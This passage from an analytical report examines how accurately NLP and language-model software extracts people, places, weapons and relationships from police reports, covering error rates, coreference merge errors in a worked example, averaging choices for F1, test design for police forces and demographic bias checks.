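The prototype uses an encoder called LUKE, which receives the text and the positions of two spans and decides which relationship, if any, holds between them. It has to do this separately for every pair. If a report has *s* spans, each can pair with *s* − 1 others. That counts every pair twice, once from each end, so the number of pairs is:

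R(s) = s(s − 1) / 2

People marked 32,203 spans in the 751 reports, or about 43 per report. A report with 43 spans has 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 candidate pairs, while one with 86 spans has 3,655, about four times as many. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of spans, long reports raise the average more than short ones lower it, so the true average per report must be above 903.

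Before running the model, the software discards pairs that the scheme does not allow, such as a time and a colour. For a report with the average mix of labels, this removes only about a quarter of the pairs, leaving some 675. People marked about 38 links per report, so the model has to reject roughly 17 pairs for each one it should keep. If the rest of the archive resembles the labelled part, processing all of it would take around 270 million separate decisions. A generative model avoids judging each pair separately by writing out all the links in one answer.

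Judging by the scores, the distance between linked items and the meaning of the link seem to matter more than the amount of training data. COUNTS may have done so well because a number usually appears right beside the thing it counts. BELONGSTO had almost twice as many examples but scored 0.23 lower, perhaps because a weapon and its owner can be sentences apart. STAY and CONTAINS require some understanding of the scene. Maoro and Geierhos accept that the model could not classify these two with reasonable accuracy, and suggest this may be because the relationships are complex and the examples are few.

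This pattern is unfortunate for an intelligence tool, because STAY links record who was where and when, which is often the first thing a detective wants to know. The model's precision on STAY was 0.56 and its recall 0.54, so it missed almost half of these links, and close to half of those it produced were wrong. The average over all decisions is misleadingly high, at 0.96, mostly because the model is good at recognising pairs with no link.

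The scheme also limits what the software could record even if it made no mistakes. STAY can start only from a person or an organisation. No relationship connects an object to a place or a time, so if officers found a knife under a bench outside the Crown, the graph could show who owned it but not where it was.

In the last step, the software enriches the spans and draws the graph. It sends each place to a geolocation service and uses the towns or states tagged on the press release to choose between streets with the same name. Using an outside service is harmless for published news, but a police force would need its own map database, because sending out every address in its intelligence reports would reveal a good deal about its investigations.

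The graph shows spans as dots and relationships as labelled arrows. On request, it also merges all mentions joined by COREF into a single dot that keeps all their links. Without merging, a man whom a report calls "the driver", "he" and "the 34-year-old" would appear as three people. However, merging also causes the error in the Mill Street log.

### The Mill Street log, step by step

The prototype's models were trained on German press releases, so the worked example below illustrates its scheme but does not test its software.

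The weapons crime type covers unauthorised possession, threats and use. The knife in the log was suspected but nobody found it, so either applying the label or leaving it off would be defensible. The prototype would at least show a score beside its choice.

The log has 19 spans, listed in the table of labels above. Every other word gets the tag O, including "thinks", "No", "found" and "states", which distinguish what someone believed or claimed from what the police established. These words stay in the source text, but no later step turns them into data.

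Nineteen spans make 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs, of which the scheme allows 137. A model that follows the scheme well would link "two" to "males", the males to the Crown and to Sunday at 2310, "he" to 2330, and a black jacket to each of "one" and "Male 1". It would also link the knife to the taller male, because the sentence uses "had" and BELONGSTO is the only relationship available.

*Times and places.* "Sun" has no date, and "2330" is even easier to misread. If an officer typed the last line after midnight and the library worked out the date from that moment, it could place Male 1's arrival on Monday night. The log also has no tagged town to show which Crown it refers to.

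*Merging.* The graph still has separate dots for the man the caller saw in a black jacket ("one"), the taller male, and Male 1. "Male 1" and "he" are clearly the same person. The model would probably also merge "one" with "Male 1" because both have a black jacket, although they may be different men.

Now suppose that the model joins "the taller male" to "Male 1" as well. Each phrase describes a single man in a short text about two, so the mistake would be easy to make. It would also be an ordinary one. Precision for COREF was 0.81 on the test set, which means that almost one in five of the model's joins was wrong. The combined dot then inherits everything:

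| | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Man seen by the caller | Black jacket | Part of Male 1 |
| Taller male | Knife | Part of Male 1 |
| Male 1 | Black jacket, 2330 | Black jacket, knife, taller, 2330 |

A caller's suspicion about one man has become a knife belonging to another, and nothing in the log supports the move.

If the model links "the taller male" to "one", and "one" to "Male 1", the graph will merge all three, even if the model compared "the taller male" with "Male 1" and correctly found no connection. Merging combines the model's separate guesses, so one wrong link is enough to make two people appear as one.

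The merge also hides Male 1's statement that he arrived after the call, which might clear him. Before the merge, an analyst could see that the group outside the Crown had one time and Male 1 another. Afterwards, Male 1 belongs to a group seen at 2310 and also has a time of 2330, so he appears to have stayed for twenty minutes. STAY records claims and observations in the same way, so the graph does not show that the 2330 time comes from his own account.

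Preventing the merge would stop the graph from linking the knife to Male 1, but the record would still be wrong. It would show the taller male with a knife, because the labels cannot express "thinks" or "No knife found". An annotator might mark "No" as a COUNT of zero, but if the model then used COREF, which can also join objects, to link both mentions of "knife", the graph would show a man with a knife whose quantity was zero. Better training cannot fix this, because a model that reproduced the human labels perfectly would reproduce the fault.

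The scheme has to change. Each link could carry two more fields, one for who said it and one for its status (stated, suspected, denied or not found). The entry would read "knife, taller male, according to the caller, suspected", with a second entry for the search that found nothing. These fields would need new labels and more of the annotation work that Maoro and Geierhos describe as slow and error-prone. The extra work would be worthwhile even if the fields covered only weapons, drugs and violence.

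The Rochester system has a partial answer to the merge. When its list of participants shows two unknown suspects in the same case, a rule stops the software from treating them as one:

PlaysRole(x, suspect_unknown, c) ∧ PlaysRole(y, suspect_unknown, c) ∧ x ≠ y ⇒ DifferentFrom(x, y)

In words, if *x* and *y* are separate entries in case *c* and both are unknown suspects, then they are different people. The rule would keep the taller male apart from the man in the black jacket only if an earlier step had listed them separately. If that step gave both men the same label, the rule would not apply.

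The Rochester rule also claims too much in the other direction, because the log does not show that the two men are different, only that nobody has established that they are the same. OWL, the language Srbinovska and colleagues used for their ontology, does not assume that two names mean two people, so it can leave the question open without a special rule when the record states neither. Still, the Rochester rule errs on the safer side. An analyst who sees two dots for one man may miss a connection, which is less serious than sending officers after the wrong man because two men appeared as one dot.

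### Joining people across reports

Coreference concerns mentions within one text, whereas *entity resolution* means deciding whether records from different reports concern the same person or thing. The problem barely arises for the German prototype, because it handles one report at a time and its sources contain no personal names. But Maoro and Geierhos suggest connecting such a system to internal databases, other police systems and open sources in future, and much of its value to a police force would come from those connections.

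Vendors already market software that makes these links. Babel Street's *Entity recognition helps link persons and organizations to the agency knowledge base* describes a hypothetical case in which an officer and an analyst discover that their investigations are connected. The software flags two people with different names who have very similar profiles and movements and are "most likely the same person". The page is an advertisement and gives no error rate for such matches.

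Typically, the software compares names, dates of birth, addresses, telephone numbers and associates, and gives each pair of records a score. If the score is above some threshold, it proposes a match or makes one automatically. A rare surname with the same date of birth is strong evidence of a match, but a black jacket or a visit to a popular pub is almost no evidence.

The formula for pairs of spans applies here too, with much larger numbers. Suppose a force holds records of 100,000 different people, which form about five billion pairs. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, it will produce about 5,000 false matches. Real systems reduce the number of pairs by comparing only records that share something, such as a surname or a district, but those records are also the easiest to confuse.

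One wrong match can lead to others. Suppose officers record Male 1's name, and the force already has a record of another man with the same name who was once arrested for assault. If the software matches them, the combined record wrongly links Male 1 to the assault arrest and the other man to the knife. It also contains more names, places and associates than either original, so it is more likely to match a third record.

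A false match can also look like corroboration, as pasted text can. If weak reports about two different men are wrongly matched to one man, the reports seem to support each other.

Software should store a match between reports as a removable link, with its score and the matching details, and keep the original records separate. If it replaces two records with one and the match is wrong, someone has to work out which person each entry came from. That may be impossible when the entries give only a common name and a black jacket.

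## Measuring how often the extraction is wrong

Software can wrongly link Male 1 to somebody else's knife, and an analyst will want to know how often it makes that kind of mistake. Maoro and Geierhos report two overall F1 scores, 0.96 and 0.77, for the model that links people, places and objects. Both scores are for the same model on the same reports, and they differ only in how they combine the results for the separate labels. An analyst can't judge from either score how far to trust a particular kind of link, such as one between a man and a pub.

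### Two averages of the same results

To get a *macro average*, a researcher calculates F1 for each label and takes the mean, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. To get a *micro average*, the researcher first adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives for all the labels, so common labels dominate:

Macro F1 = (F1 of label 1 + … + F1 of label *k*) / *k*

Micro F1 = 2 × ΣTP / (2 × ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

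The prototype gives each pair of spans exactly one label, which may be "no link". Each wrong label counts as a false positive for the label assigned and a false negative for the correct one. The total numbers of false positives and false negatives are therefore equal, and the micro average is the share of pairs that the model labelled correctly.

An average report has about 38 true links among roughly 903 possible pairs, so a program that always answered "no link" would be right about 96% of the time, which equals the prototype's micro average. On the roughly 675 pairs that the prototype checks, such a program would still be right about 94% of the time. Maoro and Geierhos give the micro average a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 0.96, so another sample of similar reports would probably give the same score, but the interval doesn't show whether the score measures the right thing.

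*Why only Micro-F1?* (Harbecke, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers who study relationship extraction usually leave correct "no link" answers out of the count. On that basis, the prototype's scores for each label and the number of links in the test reports give a micro average of about 0.76. The macro average of 0.77 also includes the "no link" score of 0.98, and would be 0.73 without it.

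Harbecke and colleagues show how much the choice of average can matter to a buyer. On one standard test collection, two models had similar micro averages, 71.5 and 72.5 out of 100, but macro averages of 43.1 and 60.3, because the first was far worse at rare relationships. On another collection, the model with the better micro average had the worse macro average. A macro average can also depend heavily on a few examples. One of the 18 relationships in the second collection had a single test example, and getting it right or wrong could move the macro average by more than five points, about the whole gap between the two models. Harbecke and colleagues recommend reporting several averages. Separate scores for each label are even more useful to an analyst, since they show that the prototype scores 0.97 on how many people there were and 0.55 on where they were.

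Reviews of the field have the same ambiguity. Lukmanjaya and colleagues class scores above 0.8 as high and those from 0.51 to 0.8 as moderate, whichever measure the original researchers used, so the prototype's relationship model would be classed as high by one average and moderate by the other.

The prototype's scores are all probably a little too high. Maoro and Geierhos compared several language models on a set of reports, picked the best, and published its scores on that same set. The best model in such a comparison usually leads partly by chance, so it would probably score slightly lower on new reports.

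### How errors multiply

Before the software can record that a person was at a place, it has to find the person, find the place and link the two. The prototype's recall for these steps is 0.91, 0.76 and 0.54:

0.91 × 0.76 × 0.54 ≈ 0.37

On this estimate, the software working alone would capture about 37 of every 100 statements that place a person at a location. The calculation counts a fact as correct only if the relationship and both of the things it connects are correct. This standard is strict but common. *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (2025), a paper on information extraction, also uses it.

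The estimate assumes that errors at each step are independent. If every step fails on the same difficult sentences, the software could capture up to 54 of the 100. If the failures never overlap, it would capture only 21. The estimate also uses the first two figures as scores for whole spans, although they measure only the first token. A model that finds "the" in "the Crown" may still miss the pub's name, and one that starts at "Crown" has found the pub despite missing the first token. Finally, the calculation assumes the relationship score was measured on correctly marked spans. In use, the relationship model receives the spans the previous model produced, including wrong ones.

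The same calculation for an object that belongs to a person gives 0.91 × 0.87 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If these rough figures hold, the software would record that a man had a knife more often than it would record where he was, which could hurt a suspect whose whereabouts give him an alibi.

The prototype lets users correct the spans before they ask for links, so a careful user could bring the figure for places close to 0.54. But nobody will correct the spans in 405,560 press releases. A force can avoid relying on these assumptions by running all the steps on new reports and counting how many finished facts are right.

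### A test on British dispatch logs

Relins and Birks checked for errors unusually thoroughly in their study of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in British dispatch logs. Their eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did not reliably follow the instructions at first, so they had a more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, produce 10,000 worked examples from the Boston reports and fine-tuned the smaller model on them.

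For each segment of text, the model first picked out up to two quotations that might indicate the problem. If it found any, it rated the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. The researchers ran every segment five times for each of the four problems, a total of 77,000 classifications. They set the *temperature*, which controls randomness in the output, to 0.7 so that uncertain answers would tend to change between runs.

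Many results did change between the five runs, which a single run would not have shown. All five usually agreed when most found no evidence, but when most found strong evidence, all five agreed in only about half to two-thirds of segments, depending on the problem. For some segments, one run found no evidence and another found strong evidence.

The model also could not keep "weak" and "moderate" apart, so Relins and Birks reduced the labels to three. A segment counted as "no evidence" if at least three runs found none and no more than one found strong evidence. It counted as "strong evidence" if at least three runs found strong evidence and no more than one found none. Everything else was "uncertain". A reviewer then checked 250 segments and agreed with the label this often:

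| | "No evidence" | "Uncertain" | "Strong evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 |

The "no evidence" labels were over 96% accurate for every problem, so the model is good, though not perfect, at filtering out logs that nobody needs to read. If it wrongly clears 5 in 131 segments for mental ill health, and the same rate applies to whole incidents, about 80 of the 2,101 incidents it cleared would contain something relevant.

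The reviewer agreed with only 16 of the 34 "strong" labels for substance misuse, judging that 13 others had some relevant evidence but not enough, and that five had none. The model had treated a single instance of drug use as a lasting problem, or had confused alcohol with drugs. It made these mistakes consistently enough to label the evidence strong in at least three of five runs, so repeating a run shows where the labels vary but doesn't reveal errors the model makes consistently.

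### Why the totals can be sound when the labels are not

Relins and Birks used the review to correct their totals. They drew a random sample, with replacement, from the 250 reviewed segments and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label, and to what. They applied those rates to all 3,850 segments, combined the segments into incidents and recorded the totals. They repeated this 10,000 times to get a middle estimate and a 95% interval for each problem.

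| Incidents with any evidence of | Before correction | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The estimate of homelessness from the model's uncorrected output was more than three times the corrected estimate. A council that used the uncorrected figure to plan hostel places would have greatly overestimated the need.

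Relins and Birks consider the corrected totals defensible because the model's errors followed patterns that the reviewer could measure. They reject using individual labels to flag or prioritise cases, because a single label cannot be corrected in this way. For substance misuse, the model found strong evidence in 88 incidents, and the correction reduced that to about 48. The correction does not identify which incidents make up the 48, and a few of them are probably among those the model had labelled "uncertain". The total is enough for a force planning its staffing, but an officer deciding whether to treat a man as a drug user needs to know whether the incident involving him is one of the 48.

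The review has weaknesses that affect the totals too. One person reviewed the segments, and Relins and Birks did not measure whether a second reviewer would have agreed. The reviewer could also see the model's label while judging each segment, which may have encouraged agreement. For "strong" labels, the researchers chose segments where four or five runs had found strong evidence, although three were enough for the label, so the real accuracy may be lower than the figure in the table. Relins and Birks reply that most of the large corrections involved plain mistakes, such as treating a hotel stay as homelessness, which any competent reviewer would catch. Their reply is convincing for homelessness, but less so for judgements about whether drinking amounts to dependence.

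Police cannot rely on this kind of correction for an intelligence system, because its output is about individuals. If the software links 200 people to weapons and a review shows that a quarter of such links are false, the force knows that about 50 people are on the list by mistake, but not which ones.

### What to compare the output with

Every score depends on a *reference standard*, the set of answers that the tester treats as correct. Using codes that staff have already entered in police databases could save the work of creating one. Relins and Birks had such codes in the control-room flags, but did not use them as a standard because the flags often failed to match the text and, they decided, measured something different. Taking the flags as the truth would give the model a precision of 39% for strong evidence of mental ill health (141 of 361 incidents), although the reviewer had agreed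 with all 57 "strong" labels checked. The match was worse for alcohol, where the model found strong evidence in only two of 82 flagged incidents and no evidence in 30.

Road crashes allow a larger comparison, because an officer typically writes a short narrative and also fills in a coded form. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, July 2026) tested six leading models on the narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models had to code six facts about each crash, such as the type of collision and the state of the road surface, or answer "unknown" if the narrative did not give enough information. The researchers compared the answers with the official database.

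They also tested two simple programs. One always gave the most common answer. The other looked for keywords, and for four of the six facts it gave a default answer, such as "not a work zone", if it found none.

The table uses Cohen's *kappa*, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answered with something other than "unknown".

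| System | Agreement with official code | Kappa | Coverage | Agreement when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.765 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
| Keyword rules | 0.571 | 0.264 | 0.672 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 (High) | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.432 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.378 | 0.266 | 0.428 | 0.879 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.328 | 0.881 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.280 | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.939 |
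| Claude Fable 5 | 0.280 | 0.237 | 0.294 | 0.945 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.251 | 0.898 |

The program that did not read the reports had higher raw agreement than every model. That advantage disappears under kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but the keyword rules still scored within 0.011 of the best model. Bharati and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the claim that the models improve on conventional text processing for this task.

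The scores are low mostly because Bharati and colleagues counted "unknown" as a disagreement whenever the form had a specific code. All six models answered "unknown" about the light in 99.5% of crashes. The narratives average 35 words, and many probably never mention the light, though the researchers did not check. Agreement depended more on the field than on the model. Five of the six models agreed with the form at least 92% of the time on whether the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist, which a narrative is likely to mention.

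This way of scoring would be harmful in intelligence work. It gave the keyword program credit for answering "no" when a report didn't mention the subject, but an analyst needs the answer "unknown" in those cases. The scoring must also penalise abstention, because a model that always answers "unknown" makes no false claims and is useless. A tester should report coverage (how often the model gives an answer) alongside accuracy, and should have people mark which reports contain the answer.

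The study's design may also have made the models perform worse. The researchers uploaded each year's narratives in one batch, several hundred at a time, through consumer websites, and ran each model once. They had no independent check on the official codes, so they could not tell a model's error from a mistake on the form.

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) made that check for Texas crashes by having three trained coders label what 400 narratives said about 16 possible factors, such as alcohol, fatigue and phone use. The coders followed the same written definitions as the models and saw neither the models' answers nor the official codes. The study's main model, Jev, is a commercial system that gives probabilities for fixed questions and writes no text. On all nine factors that the official form also covers, Jev agreed more with the coders than with the form, by a median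 of 0.26 in kappa. For drug involvement, its kappa was 0.96 against the coders and 0.48 against the form.

Much of that difference came from gaps in the forms. When Jev found a factor that was missing from the form, the coders confirmed it in 59% of cases. The rate was 77% for factors that Jev handled well and 24% for those it handled badly, so a disagreement with the official record doesn't by itself show whether Jev or the form is wrong.

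General-purpose models also did much better here than in Arkansas. Against the coders' labels, Claude Fable 5.1 reached an F1 of 0.967, Jev 0.908 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.885. Because the questions were different, the two studies do not measure how much the models improved. But the results show that a current model can be highly accurate when the question is narrow and the reference labels record what is in the text.

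### From crash reports to crime reports

Crash narratives are a fair test of whether software can process police prose. Officers write them briefly and for colleagues, and the British logs have the same gaps between text and form. The lessons about method should therefore apply to those logs too, particularly the need for simple baselines and separate scores for each field.

The accuracy figures carry over less well. Both crash studies asked fixed questions about a whole event, and neither required the software to decide which of two men had the knife. A model could score perfectly on "was a weapon mentioned?" and still attribute the weapon to the wrong person. The studies also did not separately score suspicions and denials, which matter a lot in the Mill Street log.

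The Texas factor closest to crime was whether somebody had caused a crash on purpose. Jev's precision on it was 0.33, so two in three of its positive answers were wrong. The best general-purpose model had an F1 of 0.91, which shows that the text was readable. But only five of the labelled narratives described a deliberate crash, far too few to predict how any model would perform on assaults or threats.

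### When people disagree about the text

Human labels are a better standard than old forms, but they can still be disputed. The Texas coders agreed almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, with kappas from 0.95 to 1.00. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three people applied a more complicated set of labels to messages from conversations. After three rounds of practice, their Jaccard similarity (the labels that coders share, divided by all the labels that any of them used) was only 0.52. Marking spans and links is probably closer to the second task, because annotators must decide where each phrase begins as well as what it means.

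*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with one another most on texts where human coders also disagree. A tester can therefore use disagreement between models to find unclear passages that should go to extra readers. This method will not find errors that every model makes. In Arkansas, all six models occasionally gave the same specific answer when the form showed something different.

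Maoro and Geierhos give no figure for how often their annotators agreed. They also had existing software mark organisations, places and times before people corrected the marks. This saves work, but a tired annotator may leave a doubtful suggestion in place, and a model trained on the result is then scored as correct for repeating it. This might partly explain the high score for organisations, although places were marked the same way and scored much lower.

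### A test for a police force

A police force can combine the better parts of these studies into its own test. It should start with a random sample of the reports it intends to process, including short, messy and redacted ones. On its own, a random sample will contain few reports that involve weapons. The prototype's recall of 0.86 for weapons comes from 36 reports, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.94. To measure a similar recall to within five percentage points, a force needs about 185 reports that involve weapons. If one report in 20 does, the force would have to read about 3,700 reports to find them.

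The method that needs fewer labels is to include extra reports of the kinds likely to mention weapons, then give those reports less weight in the final scores. Rafe and Das did this by sampling factors across the whole range of Jev's probabilities, including those it rated very unlikely. Without the unlikely ones, a tester can measure false alarms but not misses. Unequal weights make a sample less informative, so their 2,416 usable judgements gave about as much information as 1,265 equally weighted ones. The same labels can show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated and, if the sample is large enough, whether errors affect some groups more than others.

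Two people should label each report without seeing the software's output, the existing police codes or each other's answers. A third should settle disagreements, as Bharati and colleagues propose for a follow-up study of 400 to 600 crashes. Labellers should record what the report states and who states it, not what probably happened. Labelling can be quick if the questions are simple. The median judgement in the Texas study took 7.4 seconds, which comes to roughly three and a half hours of work per coder. Marking every span and link would take far longer.

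Testers who exclude disputed cases should report how much those cases could change the score. Rafe and Das left 49 out of their main results, then reported that Jev's F1 would have been 0.875 if it had been wrong on all of them and 0.912 if it had been right.

The results should give precision, recall and the number of true examples for each label and each kind of link, excluding correct "no link" answers. For an intelligence system, the most important scores would be those for complete facts, such as a named person at a place or a weapon linked to its alleged holder. Suspicions and denials need separate scores, since a model could get every "no knife found" wrong with little effect on its average. The force should print beside each score what a keyword search achieves on the same reports and how often the software declined to answer.

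If the software gives different answers to the same text, the force should run it on each report at least five times and publish how often important facts change. An encoder such as the German prototype's will normally give the same answer every time, right or wrong, so repeated runs would reveal little. Its developers could instead train it several times and compare the versions.

Finally, the results apply only to the force, instructions and model version that were tested. Relins and Birks warn that their prompts fit their own model and data and would need revision elsewhere. Rafe and Das kept to one version of Jev and recorded the version returned with every answer, whereas Bharati and colleagues could report only the public names of their models. A force should keep a set of labelled reports that the developers never see, as the Texas researchers did. It should rerun the test on that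 set before accepting any update, and add recent reports so that the test reflects changes in how officers write.

Even a small change to the instructions calls for rerunning the extraction, because the change could affect answers to other questions. Jev had wrongly flagged some police pursuits as aggression between drivers, so Rafe and Das added an exception and ran the same 2,000 narratives again. Among the 13 narratives that mentioned a pursuit, the number flagged for aggression fell from four to one, and the answers to the other yes-or-no questions barely changed.

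## Checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

Software with an overall recall of 0.90 can still perform much worse for some groups than for others. If a fifth of the weapons in a set of reports involve people from one ethnic group, the software could find 70% of those and 95% of the rest and still have an overall recall of 0.90. Published research on police text is little help in finding such gaps. Lukmanjaya and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found that none discussed ethical implications and only 15 reported ethics approval. Researchers may have considered these implications without writing about them, but that leaves police forces with no published discussion to draw on.

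### Where unequal treatment can start

Disparities can start with whom the police stop and write about. Official figures for England and Wales have shown for many years that police search Black people at several times the rate for White people. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, collected 4,879 American police reports through public records requests. To study race, they used 1,445 reports that each had a single arrestee and gave that person's race. Of these arrestees, 36% were Black, compared with about 14% of the US population. The places the reports came from were not a random sample, and the difference alone does not prove unfair policing. Even software that processed these reports perfectly, however, would hold a disproportionate number of records about Black people.

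Differences between groups can also start with how officers describe people. One officer may call a man "agitated" where another would call him "upset", and one may record an alibi that another leaves out. This is harder to measure because the report is often the only account of the incident. The best evidence is indirect. Walia and colleagues found that reports still contain many clues to an arrestee's race after someone has removed the obvious ones.

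The software may read some names, dialects or descriptions less accurately than others. Walia and colleagues mention the word "black", which may describe a person or an object. If the German prototype attached "black" in the Mill Street log to Male 1 instead of his jacket, the record would describe him as Black, although the log doesn't state anyone's ethnicity.

A test that compares the software's output with the report can detect only extraction errors. If an officer writes "aggressive" about a frightened man and the software extracts "aggressive", the test counts the output as correct. Someone would have to compare reports with body-camera footage to examine the officer's choice of words, and compare police records with the local population to examine who gets stopped.

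### The Boston test

In a *counterfactual* test, researchers change only one fact about a person in a text and see whether the software's answer changes. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024) describes such a test on police reports of street encounters in Boston. The language models had to find signs of the same four problems, including homelessness, that Relins and Birks later looked for in British dispatch logs.

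1. The researchers chose 100 reports, each about one clearly identifiable person, with the four problems about equally represented. They noted the race and sex that each report gave.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each report in 15 versions. These combined five entries for race (Black, White, Hispanic, Asian and unknown) with three for sex (female, male and unknown), which made 1,500 texts.
3. Llama 8B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o classified the texts. The Llama models used two sets of instructions, one taken from the human coders' codebook and one customised for the models. GPT-4o used only the codebook, so there were five set-ups in all.
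4. For each set-up and each problem, the researchers counted "positive" and "inconclusive" answers as flags and fitted a mixed-effects regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × sex + uⱼ

Here *p* is the probability of a flag, and *uⱼ* is the starting level for original report *j*. A report about someone asleep in a doorway will probably get a homelessness flag in most of its versions, and *uⱼ* accounts for that when the regression estimates the effects of race and sex.

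5. They converted the results into average changes in probability, compared with "unknown", and applied a stricter standard of significance because they were making so many comparisons. Five set-ups, four problems and six effects make 120, of which about six would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if race and sex made no difference.

Few effects remained, and the largest was 5.4 percentage points, for Asian people in the alcohol results of the smallest model with customised instructions. Llama 70B, also with customised instructions, flagged homelessness 2.07 to 3.44 points less often when the text named a race than when it named none, so the named races differed from each other by at most about 1.4 points. GPT-4o flagged alcohol dependence 2.81 points less often for Black people than for people of unknown race, and 1.99 points more often for men than for people of unknown sex.

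Relins and colleagues find this broadly reassuring, partly because the effects are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. But random variation evens out over many reports, so a small consistent shift can still matter. Over 10,000 reports about Black people, a drop of 2.81 points would mean 281 fewer flags, and the researchers warn that small effects could add up. Whether fewer flags would harm anyone depends on whether police use the flags to offer treatment or to justify suspicion.

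The regression also has separate terms for race and sex but no term for their combination. If a model treated Black men differently from both Black women and White men, the regression could average away much of the effect. The 15 versions contain the data to check this, and a repeat of the study should include the combined term.

The test needs repeating anyway, because newer models have superseded all three. The version by Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology* uses the same models and also concludes that race and sex had minimal influence. In a more recent test from medicine, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gave four small models the same cases under 16 different names. One model's average pain rating was 7.33 for every name, and the largest difference between names in any model was 0.24 points. Results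 for pain ratings are weak evidence about police reports, but the method is cheap enough for a force to try on its own model.

### What changing one word leaves in place

The Boston officers knew who they had stopped when they wrote their reports. Changing "Black" to "White" does not change the street, the clothes, the quoted speech or the officer's adjectives. If officers describe Black people's behaviour as more threatening, that description stays in all 15 versions, and software that repeats it passes the test.

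Walia and colleagues give some idea of how much information about race remains after redaction. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a report that omits names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race. The researchers had a language model rate many possible clues to race in each report, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrestee was White. They measured how often the predictions would correctly rank a report about a White arrestee against one about a non-White arrestee from the same county, which random guessing would do half the time.

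| Information available | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.82 |
| Without names, race words and skin colour | 0.70 |
| Also without locations, hairstyle, hair colour and eye colour | 0.63 |
| Only county population, alleged offence and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

Making the removals the law requires therefore left about three-fifths of the full report's advantage in predictive power over the last row. The researchers simulated each removal by dropping ratings, and a human reader might pick up more or fewer clues than their model. Some clues also reflect real differences between places and incidents. The result shows that reports about different groups differ in ways that a one-word swap doesn't change, but it doesn't show how much of that difference comes from officers' attitudes.

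Dialect is one such difference. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 211 short biographies, changing only whether the name was associated with Black or White Americans. With the names associated with Black Americans, 18 models were more likely to call the person aggressive, but the difference averaged only 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in just one model. Törnberg also wrote matched texts in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models were more likely to judge the dialect version angry, by 15 points on average, and 18 were more likely to judge it toxic, by 9 points.

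These were judgements of character and tone, whereas extraction is mostly about facts, so the percentages do not carry over directly. But a model needs to judge tone to decide whether a quoted remark is a threat, and dialect can affect facts too. A witness who says "he ain't had no knife" means that he had no knife, but a model trained on standard prose might treat the two negatives as cancelling out. A force could test for this by rewriting quoted speech in the dialects its callers use and asking speakers of those dialects to check the results.

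### Names from different backgrounds

The Boston reports had "xxx" in place of names, so the test could not show whether the models recognise some names better than others. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Mishra, He and Belli, 2020) tested 123 first names in identical sentences. The larger model from spaCy, a widely used language toolkit, recognised White women's names 96% of the time and Black men's names 78% of the time. Another model tended to mistake "Santiago" for a place. If it made that mistake with a witness's name, an intelligence chart would show the witness as a place where the suspect might have been.

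Those tools are old, but newer ones still have the problem. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) tested software that finds identifying details in English-language hospital notes for removal. They trained most of the models on notes with American details, then replaced those details with ones typical of other language backgrounds. The table shows recall.

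| Model | American | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| BERT, trained on every background except the one tested | Not reported | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

BERT missed about 1% of the identifying details in American notes and 17% to 25% of those in the others. The details include addresses, telephone numbers and hospitals, so the gap is not due to names alone. Llama 70B was much more even across groups, but a quarter of what it marked in American notes was not an identifying detail. The last row is the most useful to a developer, because varied training data nearly closed the gap even for a background the model had not seen. The developers of the German prototype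 did not train it on personal names, so it would need varied training data before a force used it on reports that name people.

On real police reports, Walia and colleagues found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, missed at least one name in 67% of narratives. Their own tool, which uses a large language model with instructions refined on such reports, missed at least one in 2%. Both rates combine all names, so they do not show whether the software missed some groups' names more often than others.

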